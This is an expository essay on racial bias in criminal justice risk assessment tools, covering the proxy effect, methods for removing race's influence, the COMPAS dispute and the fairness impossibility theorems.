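On 23 April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The White House argued that this liability violated equal treatment by requiring policies that rebalance outcomes along racial lines (*President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity*, 2025). The Department of Justice (2025) removed it from its Title VI rules on 10 December. The Department of Transportation followed in 2026, as did the Education Department that July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

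The Justice Department's change matters most for parole. If a state's risk score rates Black prisoners as higher risk on average because it counts early arrests, the department will no longer consider that a violation of Title VI. The state could still break the law by deliberately choosing an input as a substitute for race. In *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule*, the law firm Pillsbury sees a tension between this change and the attorney general's July 2025 advice that recipients of federal money evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria. Without that evaluation, a state may not know whether an input works as a substitute for race.

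States can set their own stricter rules. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets defendants use statistics to challenge a charge or a sentence without proving that any official intended to discriminate.

The new federal position also casts doubt on using race to correct an instrument. Yang and Dobbie propose two methods that use data on race when building a score, to remove the influence of race from the other inputs, but ignore each defendant's race when scoring him. They argue that this satisfies equal protection because no individual is treated differently for his race. But the Justice Department reasons that changing a practice to even out racial results is itself an intentional use of race. If the courts agree, the rule against using race in parole scores could also stop a state from using data on race to make those scores fairer.

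## What remained after race was removed

A score that does not use race can still rate one racial group as riskier than another. Part of the gap arises because the groups differ on facts the score uses, such as earlier convictions. Leaving race out can add to the gap by giving more weight to factors correlated with race. This effect can be corrected, but the correction requires data on race, whose use the Justice Department now treats with suspicion.

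### How leaving race out changes the other weights

Yang and Dobbie illustrate this with an imaginary group of 100 defendants, 50 Black and 50 white, some of whom will miss a court date if released. Their results imply these numbers:

| | Defendants | Missed court | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, no criminal record | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| White, criminal record | 15 | 10 | 66.7 |
| Black, no criminal record | 10 | 5 | 50 |
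| Black, criminal record | 40 | 35 | 87.5 |

In a regression that includes both race and criminal record, having a record adds 54.1 percentage points to a defendant's expected rate, and being Black adds 33 points. Yang and Dobbie call the 33 points the *direct effect* of race. Without race in the regression, having a record adds 70.7 points. The extra 16.6 points are the *proxy effect*.

The size of the proxy effect follows from a simple formula. Let *b* be the weight on a criminal record when the regression includes race, *r* the direct effect of race, and *s* the difference between the share of Black people among defendants with a record and the share among those without. The weight on a record when race is left out is then

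*w* = *b* + *r* × *s*

In the example, 40 of the 55 defendants with a record are Black (72.7 per cent), compared with 10 of the 45 without one (22.2 per cent), so *s* is 0.505. The formula gives 0.541 + 0.330 × 0.505, or about 0.71. The proxy effect would be zero if race did not help predict missed court dates once the regression included criminal record, or if Black and white defendants were equally likely to have a record. Because the formula is arithmetic, it holds whether or not a criminal record causes anyone to miss court.

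When the model scores race, the average expected rate for Black defendants is 60 points higher than for white defendants. Leaving race out cuts the gap to 35 points, and removing the proxy effect as well cuts it to 27. The last 27 points remain because more of the Black defendants have records.

Because the Burgess method scored each factor separately, dropping race from an early parole table would not have changed the points for neighbourhood or work record. Those points already reflected any racial differences correlated with the two factors. A regression, by contrast, divides the predictive information among its inputs, so when one is removed, the others take up part of its share.

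### Dropping everything correlated with race

A builder could try to solve the problem by also removing every input correlated with race. Petersilia and Turner (1985), in *Guideline-Based Justice*, tested how well this would work in California, using data on about 16,500 people convicted of felonies in 1980. They predicted new arrests among 511 people on probation and 511 prison inmates, first using every factor in their data and then using only those uncorrelated with race, to see how much accuracy they lost.

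Many of the factors used in sentencing were correlated with race, but the correlations were small. Few of these factors described a person's social status, and most concerned the seriousness of the crime or the person's earlier record, which sentencing guidelines are meant to take into account. Petersilia and Turner concluded that guidelines did not overcome racial disparities in sentencing, supervision and parole and might even widen them, for reasons they thought were probably intractable.

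Gottfredson and Jarjoura argued in *Race, Gender, and Guidelines-Based Decision Making* (1996) that some developers of prediction instruments had ignored race, which distorted their models without removing its influence. But removing every variable correlated with race, they argued, would weaken the predictions so much that the instruments would be useless. Ellen Kurtz, who directed research for Philadelphia's probation and parole department, said in 2012 that if you removed everything correlated with race, "you couldn't use anything".

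New York's data support her. Yang and Dobbie tested 11 inputs similar to those in the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial score, and found that all were correlated with race. The inputs included age, the current charge, earlier convictions and average income in the county of arrest.

Removing only race reduces accuracy far less. MacArthur study researchers followed more than 1,000 psychiatric patients after discharge to predict violence, and found that models without race were only trivially less accurate than those with it. Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, left race out of a tool for screening reports of child abuse partly because including it had not significantly improved accuracy. These findings fit the Illinois evidence, where nationality could have added little to the parole tables.

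Officials have removed some inputs correlated with race and kept others. The federal Salient Factor Score of 1977 counted schooling, work and a planned home with a wife or children. The US Parole Commission later dropped such items because they were "heavily correlated with race", and by 1991 nearly everything left in the score concerned convictions, imprisonment and supervision. Virginia removed employment and marital status from its sentencing tool in 2012. The version for larceny now uses age, sex, earlier felony convictions, earlier imprisonments and whether the person was already under supervision.

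Criminal history is also correlated with race, so these changes did not make the scores independent of race. They increased criminal history's influence by removing the facts that had diluted it.

### Harcourt's argument about criminal history

Harcourt (2010), in *Risk as a Proxy for Race*, argued that risk had "collapsed into prior criminal history" and that criminal history had become a proxy for race. Reformers at the time hoped to use risk scores to shrink American prisons, since a governor who releases only low-risk prisoners is less open to blame if one of them commits a crime. Harcourt replied that this would worsen the racial imbalance in prisons. Marquette University Law School's *Racial Disparities and Risk Assessment* (2010) explains his concern that early release based on risk would disproportionately benefit white prisoners.

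Suppose a state holds 1,000 Black and 1,000 white prisoners, and 30 per cent of the Black prisoners and 40 per cent of the white prisoners have low scores. If the state releases everyone with a low score, 700 Black and 600 white prisoners remain, and the Black share of the prison population rises from 50 to 54 per cent. Harcourt would be right that the imbalance had worsened, but 300 Black prisoners would have been released. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether one cares more about the racial ratio or the number of people in prison.

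Harcourt's solution was to send fewer people to prison. He cited evidence that American prisons had filled up mainly because of new admissions, not longer sentences. But officials would still have to decide whom to spare, and if they spared people with short criminal records, the same racial imbalance could follow.

In *Risk as a Proxy for Race*, Harcourt (2015) added that risk scores are likely to produce a "ratchet effect" on everyone in the higher-risk categories, harming their work, education and family life. The closer supervision of men with bad scores in Illinois could have had a similar effect by adding violations to the records that later scores used.

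The historical half of his argument is only partly right. Gross agrees that the number of factors in parole models shrank as more states adopted them, and the Salient Factor Score followed this pattern. But the most popular tool when Gross wrote in 2008, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, has 54 items, including ones on work, money, housing, friends, leisure, drinking and attitudes. Harcourt attributes its breadth partly to prison systems' use of it for other purposes.

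Other critics object more to the social items than to criminal history. In *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (2014), Sonja Starr accepts that criminal history is already central to sentencing but objects to adding demographic and socioeconomic facts. She argues that a person is no more to blame for a crime because he is poor or unmarried. It is hard to satisfy both Starr and Harcourt, because removing the social items, as Starr recommends, makes the score depend more on criminal history, which is what worries Harcourt.

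### A test on people under federal supervision

In *Risk, Race, & Recidivism* (2016), Skeem and Lowenkamp tested these claims on the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which federal probation officers complete when someone begins supervision. Its 15 items are worth up to 18 points, with higher scores meaning higher risk. Criminal history, which here includes age, accounts for nine of the points. The rest cover work and education, social networks, drugs and alcohol, and attitudes. Officers use the score to decide how closely to supervise people and what services to offer. Lowenkamp worked for the federal courts' administrative office, which developed the tool, though he advised against using it for sentencing or release without further research.

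The researchers began with 150,614 people whom officers had assessed between August 2010 and November 2013. They kept Black and white people with complete records and at least a year of follow-up, which left 48,475. They then matched each Black person at random with a white person of the same age and sex who had committed the same type of offence, giving a sample of 33,074. Over an average follow-up of nearly three years, police arrested 31 per cent of the Black group and 24 per cent of the white group. For violent offences, the figures were 9 and 6 per cent.

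#### The gap in scores

Black people scored 7.37 on average and white people 6.23. The gap of 1.1 points is about a third of a standard deviation, so the two groups' scores overlapped a great deal. Criminal history accounted for 66 per cent of the gap and work and education for 28 per cent. Social networks, substance abuse and attitudes contributed almost nothing.

Matching made the gap smaller because the unmatched Black group was younger and included more men, which raised its average score. Among all 48,475 people, the gap was 1.9 points, more than half a standard deviation, and criminal history accounted for 73 per cent of it. The matched figure is more useful for isolating race from age, sex and offence, but the unmatched figure is better for judging what the tool does in practice, since officers don't score people in matched pairs.

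#### Predictive bias

Skeem and Lowenkamp checked the tool for bias with the standard method for educational and employment tests, which is to see whether a given score predicts the same outcome in every group. The tool largely passed, because arrest rates rose with scores in almost the same way for Black and white people, and adding race to the score did not significantly improve predictions of arrest for any offence.

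Race slightly improved predictions of violent arrest. In the moderate-risk category, police arrested 16 per cent of Black people and 14 per cent of white people for violence, so the score slightly overstated white people's risk relative to Black people's. In the unmatched sample, the score overstated it for both kinds of arrest.

The tool also ranked people reasonably well in both groups. In a randomly chosen pair of one person later arrested for violence and one who was not, the first had the higher score 72 per cent of the time among Black people and 75 per cent among white people.

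#### Proxy or mediator?

Skeem and Lowenkamp rejected Harcourt's description of criminal history as a proxy for race. Under their strict definition, criminal history would be a proxy only if race alone predicted arrest as well as the two together. They found that criminal history predicted violent arrest much better than race did (a correlation of 0.21, compared with 0.05). They concluded that it was a *mediator*, a step on the path between race and arrest, and estimated that it accounted for 76 per cent of race's effect on later violent arrest.

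The correlation between criminal history and race was only 0.17, so a person's record gives little indication of whether he is Black. Criminal history is therefore not a proxy for race in the strict sense. But Harcourt's prediction about prisons requires only that Black people have worse scores on average and that criminal history is the main reason, and Skeem and Lowenkamp found both.

They also considered whether biased records were merely predicting biased arrests, and answered "In a word—no", which is too confident. They point out that the other items improved predictions beyond criminal history. This shows that the tool measures more than a police record, but the outcome was still arrest. The evidence that similar tools also predict offences people admit to is stronger. The victim surveys suggest that violent arrests are also a fairly reliable measure, but only about a quarter of the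 people arrested during the follow-up were arrested for violence. For the others, the test could not detect unequal policing that had affected both the earlier records and the later arrests.

Skeem and Lowenkamp propose relying less on criminal history and more on items that show little racial difference. Some of these items, such as employment, can also change, unlike past convictions. Among high-risk people, 79 per cent were unemployed at their first assessment and 49 per cent at their second.

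### Using race to remove its influence

If leaving race out distorts the other weights, a builder can include race when estimating those weights and ignore it when scoring people. Gottfredson and Jarjoura discussed the distortion problem in 1996. Yang and Dobbie developed two procedures from this idea and tested both on New York data.

They call their main procedure the "colorblinding-inputs" algorithm. It has two steps:

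1. The builder runs a regression on past cases that includes race along with every other input. Because race has its own weight, the other inputs no longer pick up its influence.
2. To score a new person, the builder keeps the weights on the other inputs and replaces the person's race with the average for the whole population, so that everybody gets the same value.

In the imaginary group of 100, half the defendants are Black, so the model adds half of the 33 points, or 16.5, to everyone's expected rate. The expected rate is then 20.3 per cent for defendants without a record and 74.4 per cent for those with one, whatever their race. The ordinary model without race gives 11.1 and 81.8 per cent, so the correction makes a criminal record count for less.

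Their other procedure estimates the weights from white defendants only and applies them to everyone. In the example, a record then adds 66.6 points. Yang and Dobbie reason that if police treat Black people unfairly, past record may predict future conduct more reliably among white people.

But if a Black man has four convictions where a white man who behaved the same way would have two, a weight estimated from white men is still applied to all four. Yang and Dobbie acknowledge that neither procedure corrects records that measure Black and white people's conduct unequally, whether those records are the inputs or the outcome being predicted. They knew of no systematic way to correct them.

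#### The New York test

Yang and Dobbie used 264,379 criminal cases against Black and white men whom New York City judges had released before trial between November 2008 and November 2013. Black men accounted for 76 per cent of the cases. They averaged 2.3 earlier misdemeanour convictions, compared with 1.1 for white men, and missed court in 16 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for white men. Missing court was the only risk that New York judges could legally consider when setting bail.

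After allowing for age, charges and record, Black men were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss court. When Yang and Dobbie left race out, the other weights changed only slightly. Being ten years older lowered the expected rate by 2.8 points instead of 2.6, and a drink-driving charge lowered it by 7.2 points instead of 6.4. The weight on earlier failures to appear hardly changed. The weight on a criminal record rose by almost a third in the imaginary example, but in the real data the proxy effect worked mainly through age and the current charge.

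The researchers then simulated releasing the men with the lowest scores:

| Model | Black share of those released, half released (%) | Missed court (%) | Black share of those released, 70% released (%) | Missed court (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race scored | 63.6 | 8.35 | 69.0 | 10.13 |
| Race left out | 69.5 | 8.38 | 71.8 | 10.20 |
| Race used only to set the weights | 70.4 | 8.40 | 72.2 | 10.23 |
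| Weights from white men only | 70.3 | 8.42 | 71.8 | 10.29 |

With half the men released, leaving race out raised the Black share of those released by 5.9 percentage points. Removing the proxy effect raised it by another 0.9. Yang and Dobbie estimate that this second change would have released about 3,500 more Black defendants citywide over the five years, with 76 more failures to appear. With 70 per cent released, the weights from white men did no better than leaving race out.

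The correction made a difference to some people, but a much smaller one than the original decision not to score race. Not scoring race raised the share of released men who missed court by only 0.03 percentage points. None of the models predicted well, and even the one that scored race explained only 4.5 per cent of the variation in who missed court.

### Objections to using race in this way

The main legal objection is that a government that uses race to calculate a score is using a racial classification, whatever its purpose. Yang and Dobbie quote the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, who wrote that this kind of process "explicitly discriminates" to prevent discrimination.

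Yang and Dobbie argue that their formula treats no one differently because of race. They also point out that governments may lawfully collect data on race in the census and may be aware of race when they draw voting districts, as long as race does not override the other criteria.

The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on university admissions weakened their 2020 reply. A white defendant could argue that he was detained because of the correction. If the number of people detained is fixed, releasing 3,500 more Black defendants means detaining about 3,500 more white ones, and the builder changed the weights because of data on race. The state could answer that nobody is entitled to the distorted weights that the ordinary method produces. No ruling described in the literature on these methods settles which argument would win.

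#### Is the corrected score fairer?

Yang and Dobbie call any gap due to direct or proxy effects "unwarranted". But the proxy effect does not raise expected rates for Black defendants above their recorded rates. In the imaginary group, the model without race gives every defendant with a record an 81.8 per cent chance of missing court. This understates the risk for Black defendants with records, whose true rate is 87.5 per cent, and overstates it for white defendants with records, whose true rate is 66.7 per cent. Removing the proxy effect lowers the expected rate for Black defendants further below the recorded rate.

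So someone who trusts the records and cares only about accuracy has no reason to make the correction. But there is a good moral reason to make it if the remaining racial difference comes from unequal policing or unrecorded hardships, because the correction keeps that difference from affecting people's scores through their age or criminal record.

#### Different formulas for different races

Another proposal would use a defendant's race to choose the formula, or "track", that scores him. If stable housing was a weaker predictor for Black defendants than for white ones, the tool would count it only for white defendants. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman has argued that tracks may be lawful because race affects the defendant only remotely, by determining which other facts count, and because tracks do not rely on a generalisation about a race.

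Purves and Davis (2023), in *Should Algorithms That Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?*, give the example of two men awaiting sentence with identical histories, including two convictions for drug possession. The formula for white defendants adds two points for each conviction, while the formula for Black defendants adds one, because police target Black people for drug arrests. Each man gets six points for everything else, and ten points counts as high risk. The white man therefore scores ten and is rated high risk, while the Black man scores eight and is not. Race alone directly causes the difference in their ratings.

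Some scholars think separate prediction formulas for Black and white defendants may be easier to defend than a higher high-risk threshold for Black defendants. A higher threshold puts every white defendant at a disadvantage, whereas separate formulas could in principle benefit both groups by making predictions more accurate, although some individuals in each group would do worse.

Yang and Dobbie's procedures avoid the problem in the drug-conviction example. They use one formula for everyone, and scoring a defendant doesn't require knowing his race.

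#### The difference from 1931

Clark Tibbitts also used data on race to build a score in 1931, and a critic could use the comparison against Yang and Dobbie. But Tibbitts gave Black youths at Pontiac an unfavourable mark for their race, so changing only a youth's recorded race would have changed his score, whereas changing a defendant's recorded race in Yang and Dobbie's scoring step would not. Tibbitts also added marks for a Black neighbourhood without correcting for its overlap with race. Yang and Dobbie include race in the regression to remove the other inputs' overlap with it.

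These differences in method matter more than the difference in purpose, because a tool built with good intentions could also do harm. A tool that used the 1931 method to help Black prisoners would still score individuals by race.

Leaving race out is not a complete defence. In *Learning to Discriminate*, Davies and Douglas (2024) examine the common belief that a tool avoids direct racial discrimination as long as race is not one of its variables. If an instrument's other inputs identified race almost perfectly, removing race would change little. The weak correlation that Skeem and Lowenkamp found suggests that criminal history alone is far from identifying race that well, but a tool with hundreds of inputs might come closer.

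### Present-day instruments

All eight of the common criminal justice tools that Yang and Dobbie reviewed in 2020 left out race, and all of them used past crime. They differed on most other things. This table shows six tools that score individuals, with Virginia's sentencing tool in its revised form:

| Tool | Decision | Employment | Education | Criminal history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment | Pretrial release | No | No | Yes |
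| Virginia pretrial tool | Pretrial release | Yes | No | Yes |
| Virginia nonviolent tool, since 2012 | Sentencing | No | No | Yes |
| COMPAS | Sentencing and parole | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Level of Service Inventory-Revised | Sentencing and parole | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Salient Factor Score, 1991 version | Parole | No | No | Yes |

Yang and Dobbie found no clear principle behind these choices. Builders who excluded employment because it was correlated with race kept criminal history, which was also correlated with race. Keeping criminal history is understandable, since it is a strong predictor and most people think it is relevant to punishment, but correlation with race cannot be the whole reason for leaving employment out.

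Yang and Dobbie knew of no tool that used either of their procedures, though a proposed scale in Pennsylvania came close. The state's sentencing commission found that race and county both predicted reoffending. It left them out of its risk scale but controlled for them when estimating the effects of the other factors, much as in the first step of the colorblinding procedure. The state had not adopted the scale by 2020.

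State laws have given risk scores a firmer role than the Illinois parole board gave Burgess's. Kentucky requires sentencing judges to consider them, while Louisiana allows some courts to use them before sentencing. New York's 2019 bail law requires any pretrial tool to be public, tested for accuracy and free of racial bias. A developer could meet the bias requirement by leaving out race, removing the effects of proxies for race, or equalising some measure of error across racial groups, and each method would produce a different tool.

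In federal prisons, a tool called PATTERN helps determine who is eligible for early release programmes, so a score can again affect how long someone stays in prison. According to Purves and Davis, the Justice Department disclosed in December 2021 that the tool's error rates differed between white and non-white prisoners.

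## In what sense the instruments were biased

The Justice Department's disclosure about PATTERN concerned error rates, and unequal error rates are only one of the things people mean when they call a risk score biased. The scoring rule may treat two people with otherwise identical files differently because of their race. The same score may mean a higher risk in one group than in another. The instrument may rate harmless people as high-risk more often in one group. Or the outcome data behind it may misrepresent what people did. An instrument can have one of these faults without the others, so two people can agree on every figure and still disagree about whether it is biased.

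### Four faults in a parole table

#### Unequal treatment of like cases

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, use the term *anti-classification* for the rule that two people who differ only in a protected characteristic, such as race, must get the same decision. A parole table can be checked against this rule without outcome data, by changing the race on a man's file and adding up his points again to see whether the total changes. At Pontiac the total changed because Tibbitts's black mark depended on race. Burgess's Joliet table broke the same rule for national origin whenever two nationalities fell on different sides of the average.

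Slobogin (2021), in *Preventive Justice*, defends COMPAS, the commercial score from the *Loomis* case, on the ground that it does not score race but gives higher ratings to people with certain risk factors, a larger share of whom happen to be Black. The Pontiac table cannot be defended this way because it did score race.

#### Miscalibration

A score is *calibrated* if people with the same score violate parole at the same rate, whatever their group. The Burgess table in the jobs example failed this test because it gave a 30 per cent risk both to Black men whose risk was 20 per cent and to white men whose risk was 40 per cent. If the table had scored jobs and left out race, its rates of 20 and 40 per cent would have been right for both races.

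The builders of the real Illinois tables did not check for this fault by race, so whether the tables had it is unknown. A youth at Pontiac who received three unfavorable marks for what was largely one fact probably got a worse score than he should have. But the tables also left out facts that may have differed between the races, and those omissions could have pushed the error in the opposite direction.

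A discriminatory table can also easily be calibrated. Suppose the board in the jobs example had a table that scored only race. It would forecast 26 per cent for every white man and 34 per cent for every Black man, and each forecast would be exactly right for its group. A Black man with a job, whose risk was 20 per cent, would still be scored at 34 per cent. Corbett-Davies and Goel make this point about redlining, the practice of refusing loans by district. A bank that estimates risk from neighbourhood alone, and ignores income and credit history, can have calibrated scores and still turn away reliable borrowers who live in poor areas.

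#### Unequal error rates

The *false positive rate* is the share rated high risk among people who would not violate parole. Suppose the board in the jobs example scores men only on whether they have a job and rates every man without one as high risk. Of the 740 white men who would keep parole, 180 have no job, so their false positive rate is 24 per cent. Of the 660 Black men who would keep parole, 420 have no job, so their rate is 64 per cent. This table does not use race and is perfectly calibrated, yet among men who would keep parole, it rates Black men as high risk more than twice as often as white men.

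#### A distorted outcome record

Corbett-Davies and Goel call this *label bias*, where the label is the outcome that the instrument learns to predict. The table in the earlier example of unequal detection had this bias. It matched the records but ranked one group as the worse risk, although both groups had reoffended equally often.

Researchers calculate calibration and error rates from the same records, so neither test can reveal faults in those records. Chouldechova (2017) calls this a key limitation of her analysis in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. She cites figures showing that American police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have done so.

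### Two groups with different violation rates

An accurate, calibrated score will usually have unequal error rates across groups. Suppose 20 per cent of the 1,000 parolees in Group A violate parole, and 40 per cent of the 1,000 in Group B do. The instrument rates each person "high", meaning a 60 per cent risk, or "low", meaning a 10 per cent risk, and these risks are correct in both groups.

The violation rates determine how many people in each group have high ratings. If everyone in a group had a low rating, 100 people would violate. Each high rating in place of a low one raises the expected number of violators by 0.5. Group A has 200 violators, which is 100 more than if everyone had a low rating, so 200 of its members must have high ratings. Group B has 400 violators, which is 300 more, so 600 of its members must have high ratings.

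| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High rating | 200 | 600 |
| High rating, violated | 120 | 360 |
| High rating, did not violate | 80 | 240 |
| Low rating | 800 | 400 |
| Low rating, violated | 80 | 40 |
| Low rating, did not violate | 720 | 360 |
| False positive rate | 80 of 800 (10%) | 240 of 600 (40%) |
| Violators with a low rating | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |

Among people who would have kept parole, those in Group B are four times as likely as those in Group A to get a high risk rating. Among violators, those in Group A are four times as likely as those in Group B to get a low one. These figures would be the same if the instrument used only criminal records, without group membership, and more people in Group B had long records.

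Chouldechova calculates how such a gap affects time in custody. If a high rating adds 24 months and a low rating adds none, then among people who would have kept parole, those in Group A serve 2.4 extra months on average and those in Group B serve 9.6. The 7.2-month difference is the 24 months multiplied by the gap between the two groups' false positive rates.

A board could make the error rates equal only by giving some people ratings that didn't match their known risk. It would have to choose at random about 185 people in Group A with a 10 per cent risk and rate them high, and about 138 people in Group B with a 60 per cent risk and rate them low. Both error rates would then be about 31 per cent in each group. But the score would no longer be calibrated, because a high rating would mean a 36 per cent risk in Group A and a 60 per cent risk in Group B. If the board released everyone with a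 low rating, it would release 46 fewer people than before, and there would be about 65 more violations.

These harms depend on how little information the instrument uses. Better information about individuals would let the board distinguish violators from others more accurately in both groups, which would lower all the error rates.

### The impossibility result

The conflict in this example is a general one. Chouldechova relates the quantities in a single formula. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *PPV* the share of people with a high rating who go on to violate, *FNR* the share of violators who get a low rating, and *FPR* the false positive rate. Then

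*FPR* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *PPV*) / *PPV*] × (1 − *FNR*)

This gives 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 10 per cent, in Group A and 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.9, or 40 per cent, in Group B. If a high rating means the same in both groups, they have the same *PPV*. If their base rates then differ, they cannot have both the same *FPR* and the same *FNR*, unless everyone with a high rating violates parole.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores with any number of levels. They ask for three things:

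- The scores have calibration within each group.
- People who will not violate have the same average score in both groups.
- People who will violate have the same average score in both groups.

An instrument can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or if it predicts perfectly. The reason takes a few lines. In a group with calibrated scores, the average score equals the base rate *p*. Let *x* be the average score of the people who will not violate and *y* that of the people who will. Then (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which rearranges to

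*x* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*)

Under this equation, two groups with different values of *p* can have the same *x* and *y* only if prediction is perfect, with *y* equal to 1 and *x* equal to 0. In the example, *x* is 15 per cent and *y* is 40 per cent in Group A, and *x* is 30 per cent and *y* is 55 per cent in Group B.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that an instrument can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it comes close to perfect prediction or the groups have nearly equal base rates. The theorem covers any way of assigning risks, so it applies to a parole board's private estimates as well as to a table.

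The relevant base rates in the parole tables are recorded violation rates. If these differed between Black and white parolees in Illinois, as Tibbitts's black mark implies for Pontiac, no method of scoring could have passed every test, even with race removed. This is true whether the recorded difference came from conduct or from enforcement, though the source matters a great deal in deciding what to do about it.

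### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, under the title *Machine Bias*. According to Huq (2019), in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, COMPAS uses the answers to some 137 questions to rank people from 1 to 10. ProPublica compared the scores with what happened over the next two years. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the figures for 7,214 defendants:

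| | Black defendants (%) | White defendants (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a high-risk label | 44.9 | 23.5 |
| Reoffended, but had a low-risk label | 28.0 | 47.7 |

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that similar proportions of Black and white defendants labeled high-risk had reoffended. ProPublica had measured error rates instead, and both sides' figures were correct.

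Chouldechova examined 6,150 of the defendants and found recorded reoffending rates of 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Because COMPAS was approximately calibrated, this difference meant that its error rates also had to differ between the two groups. She estimated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping a high rating equally predictive of reoffending for both groups, would have meant failing to rate as high risk about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who reoffended.

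The gap remains when the line for "high risk" is raised, as some critics of ProPublica thought it should be, since ProPublica had counted medium scores as well. Slobogin reports that when only the highest category counts, the false positive rates fall to 16 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for white defendants, a larger ratio than before. Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants before this adjustment and 1.7 times after it.

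#### What research has settled since

The arithmetic is no longer in dispute, but researchers have not agreed on which measure, if any, shows that a score is unfair. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes COMPAS as having equal calibration and unequal false positive rates, and attributes the disagreement to the different perspectives of its designers and the journalists.

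The philosopher Robert Long argues in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) that equal false positive rates have no direct bearing on fairness. One reason to agree is that the rate depends on who else is in the group. Suppose the police begin arresting many low-risk people from Group B, and 1,000 more of its members enter the system, each with a 10 per cent risk of violating parole and a low rating. The group's false positive rate falls from 40 to 16 per cent, because 900 of the new people will keep parole and all of them were rated low. Nobody's score has changed, so it would be odd to call the instrument fairer.

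Calibration has its own difficulty. The usual argument for it is that a score then "means the same thing" whatever a person's race. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that everyone belongs to many groups at once. The race-only table in the jobs example gave a Black man with a job a score of 34 per cent, which matches the rate for Black men but not the rate for men with jobs. Calibration by race gives no reason to treat 34 per cent as his own risk. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every possible group. Hu sums up the philosophical work as mostly negative, with few of the statistical conditions possibly necessary for fairness and none sufficient.

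Michele Loi and Christoph Heitz conclude in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) that fairness may require calibration in some settings and not in others. Calibration seems to have mattered for parole in Illinois, because the board saw a violation rate printed beside each score. If that rate was wrong for Black prisoners, the report misled the board about them.

Deborah Hellman argues instead, in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), that a score's meaning bears on what an official should believe, while fairness usually concerns what he does. She proposes comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In Group A the instrument wrongly gives 80 people a high rating and misses 80 violators, a ratio of one to one. In Group B the ratio is 240 to 40, or six to one. A board that held everyone with a high rating would therefore hold six non-violators for each violator it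 missed in Group B, compared with one in Group A. Hellman thinks unequal ratios are a reason to suspect unfairness, but not proof of it.

Her measure is useful to a parole board because it shows who is harmed by the board's caution, but it also changes with the base rates. The board in the example held people with a 60 per cent risk and released people with a 10 per cent risk in both groups, so it did not value a harmless person's freedom less in Group B. The suspicion that it did would be justified if the 40 per cent base rate came partly from unequal enforcement.

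### Judging a person by a group average

If every figure in the example is correct and the records are sound, then of every 100 people with a high rating, 60 will violate parole and 40 will not, and the board cannot tell them apart. Testing for accuracy cannot settle whether the board may hold all 100 because of the 60, since that is a moral question.

In *Law and the Crystal Ball* (1979), one of the earliest full treatments of statistical prediction in law, the American lawyer Barbara Underwood accepted that statistical methods often predict better than officials do. But she worried that forecasting a person's conduct from his traits treats him as an object with a predictable course and ignores his capacity to choose. The worry is greatest when the trait is outside his control, as a prisoner's father's birthplace is, rather than something he could improve, such as his job.

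In *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, Sonja Starr argues from discrimination law against modern instruments that score sex, poverty, family background and neighbourhood. She calls the practice discrimination "sanitized by scientific language" and writes that virtually the same case holds for parole as for sentencing. She notes that the Supreme Court has rejected true generalisations as a ground for unequal treatment in cases on poor defendants as well as on sex. A regression can estimate a group's average fairly precisely and still predict little about what one member will do.

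Frederick Schauer, a legal philosopher, gave the best-known reply in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He argued that all judgement about people relies on generalisations. A board member reassured by an employer's letter is relying on how men with jobs usually behave. Interviews also depend on generalisations, because a steady gaze or an apology counts only if people who show them tend to keep their word. On this view a board cannot judge an individual without generalising about groups, so it can only choose between better and worse generalisations. Schauer's examples include compulsory retirement for airline pilots, which grounds many who are still fit but may be safer than relying on tests of each pilot.

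Slobogin also argues that officials without a score still make predictions. He cites a 2015 study that found no racial bias in the release decisions of parole boards that used actuarial instruments. Modern instruments leave out race, so this result does not apply to a table that scored race.

Schauer's argument defeats the claim that using group averages is always wrong, since no board could then decide anything. But it leaves open whether putting a generalisation into a score changes decisions. Starr ran a small experiment in which people chose sentences for two fictional defendants. They gave the longer sentence to the defendant who seemed more to blame when they had no risk scores, but to the riskier one when they did. The result is tentative because the participants were not judges deciding real cases, but it suggests that people can give a forecast more weight when it is expressed as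 a number.

Schauer treated race as a special case. He thought a society may have good reason to give up even accurate generalisations based on race, because people have long given it far more weight than its predictive value justifies.

### Whether race differs from age and sex

People don't choose their race, sex or date of birth, so if Underwood's point about control were the whole objection to scoring race, an instrument would also have to drop sex and age. Age is among the most useful predictors, and most modern instruments keep it.

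A rule that marks down the young burdens everyone for a time, until they grow older, whereas a mark for race is permanent.

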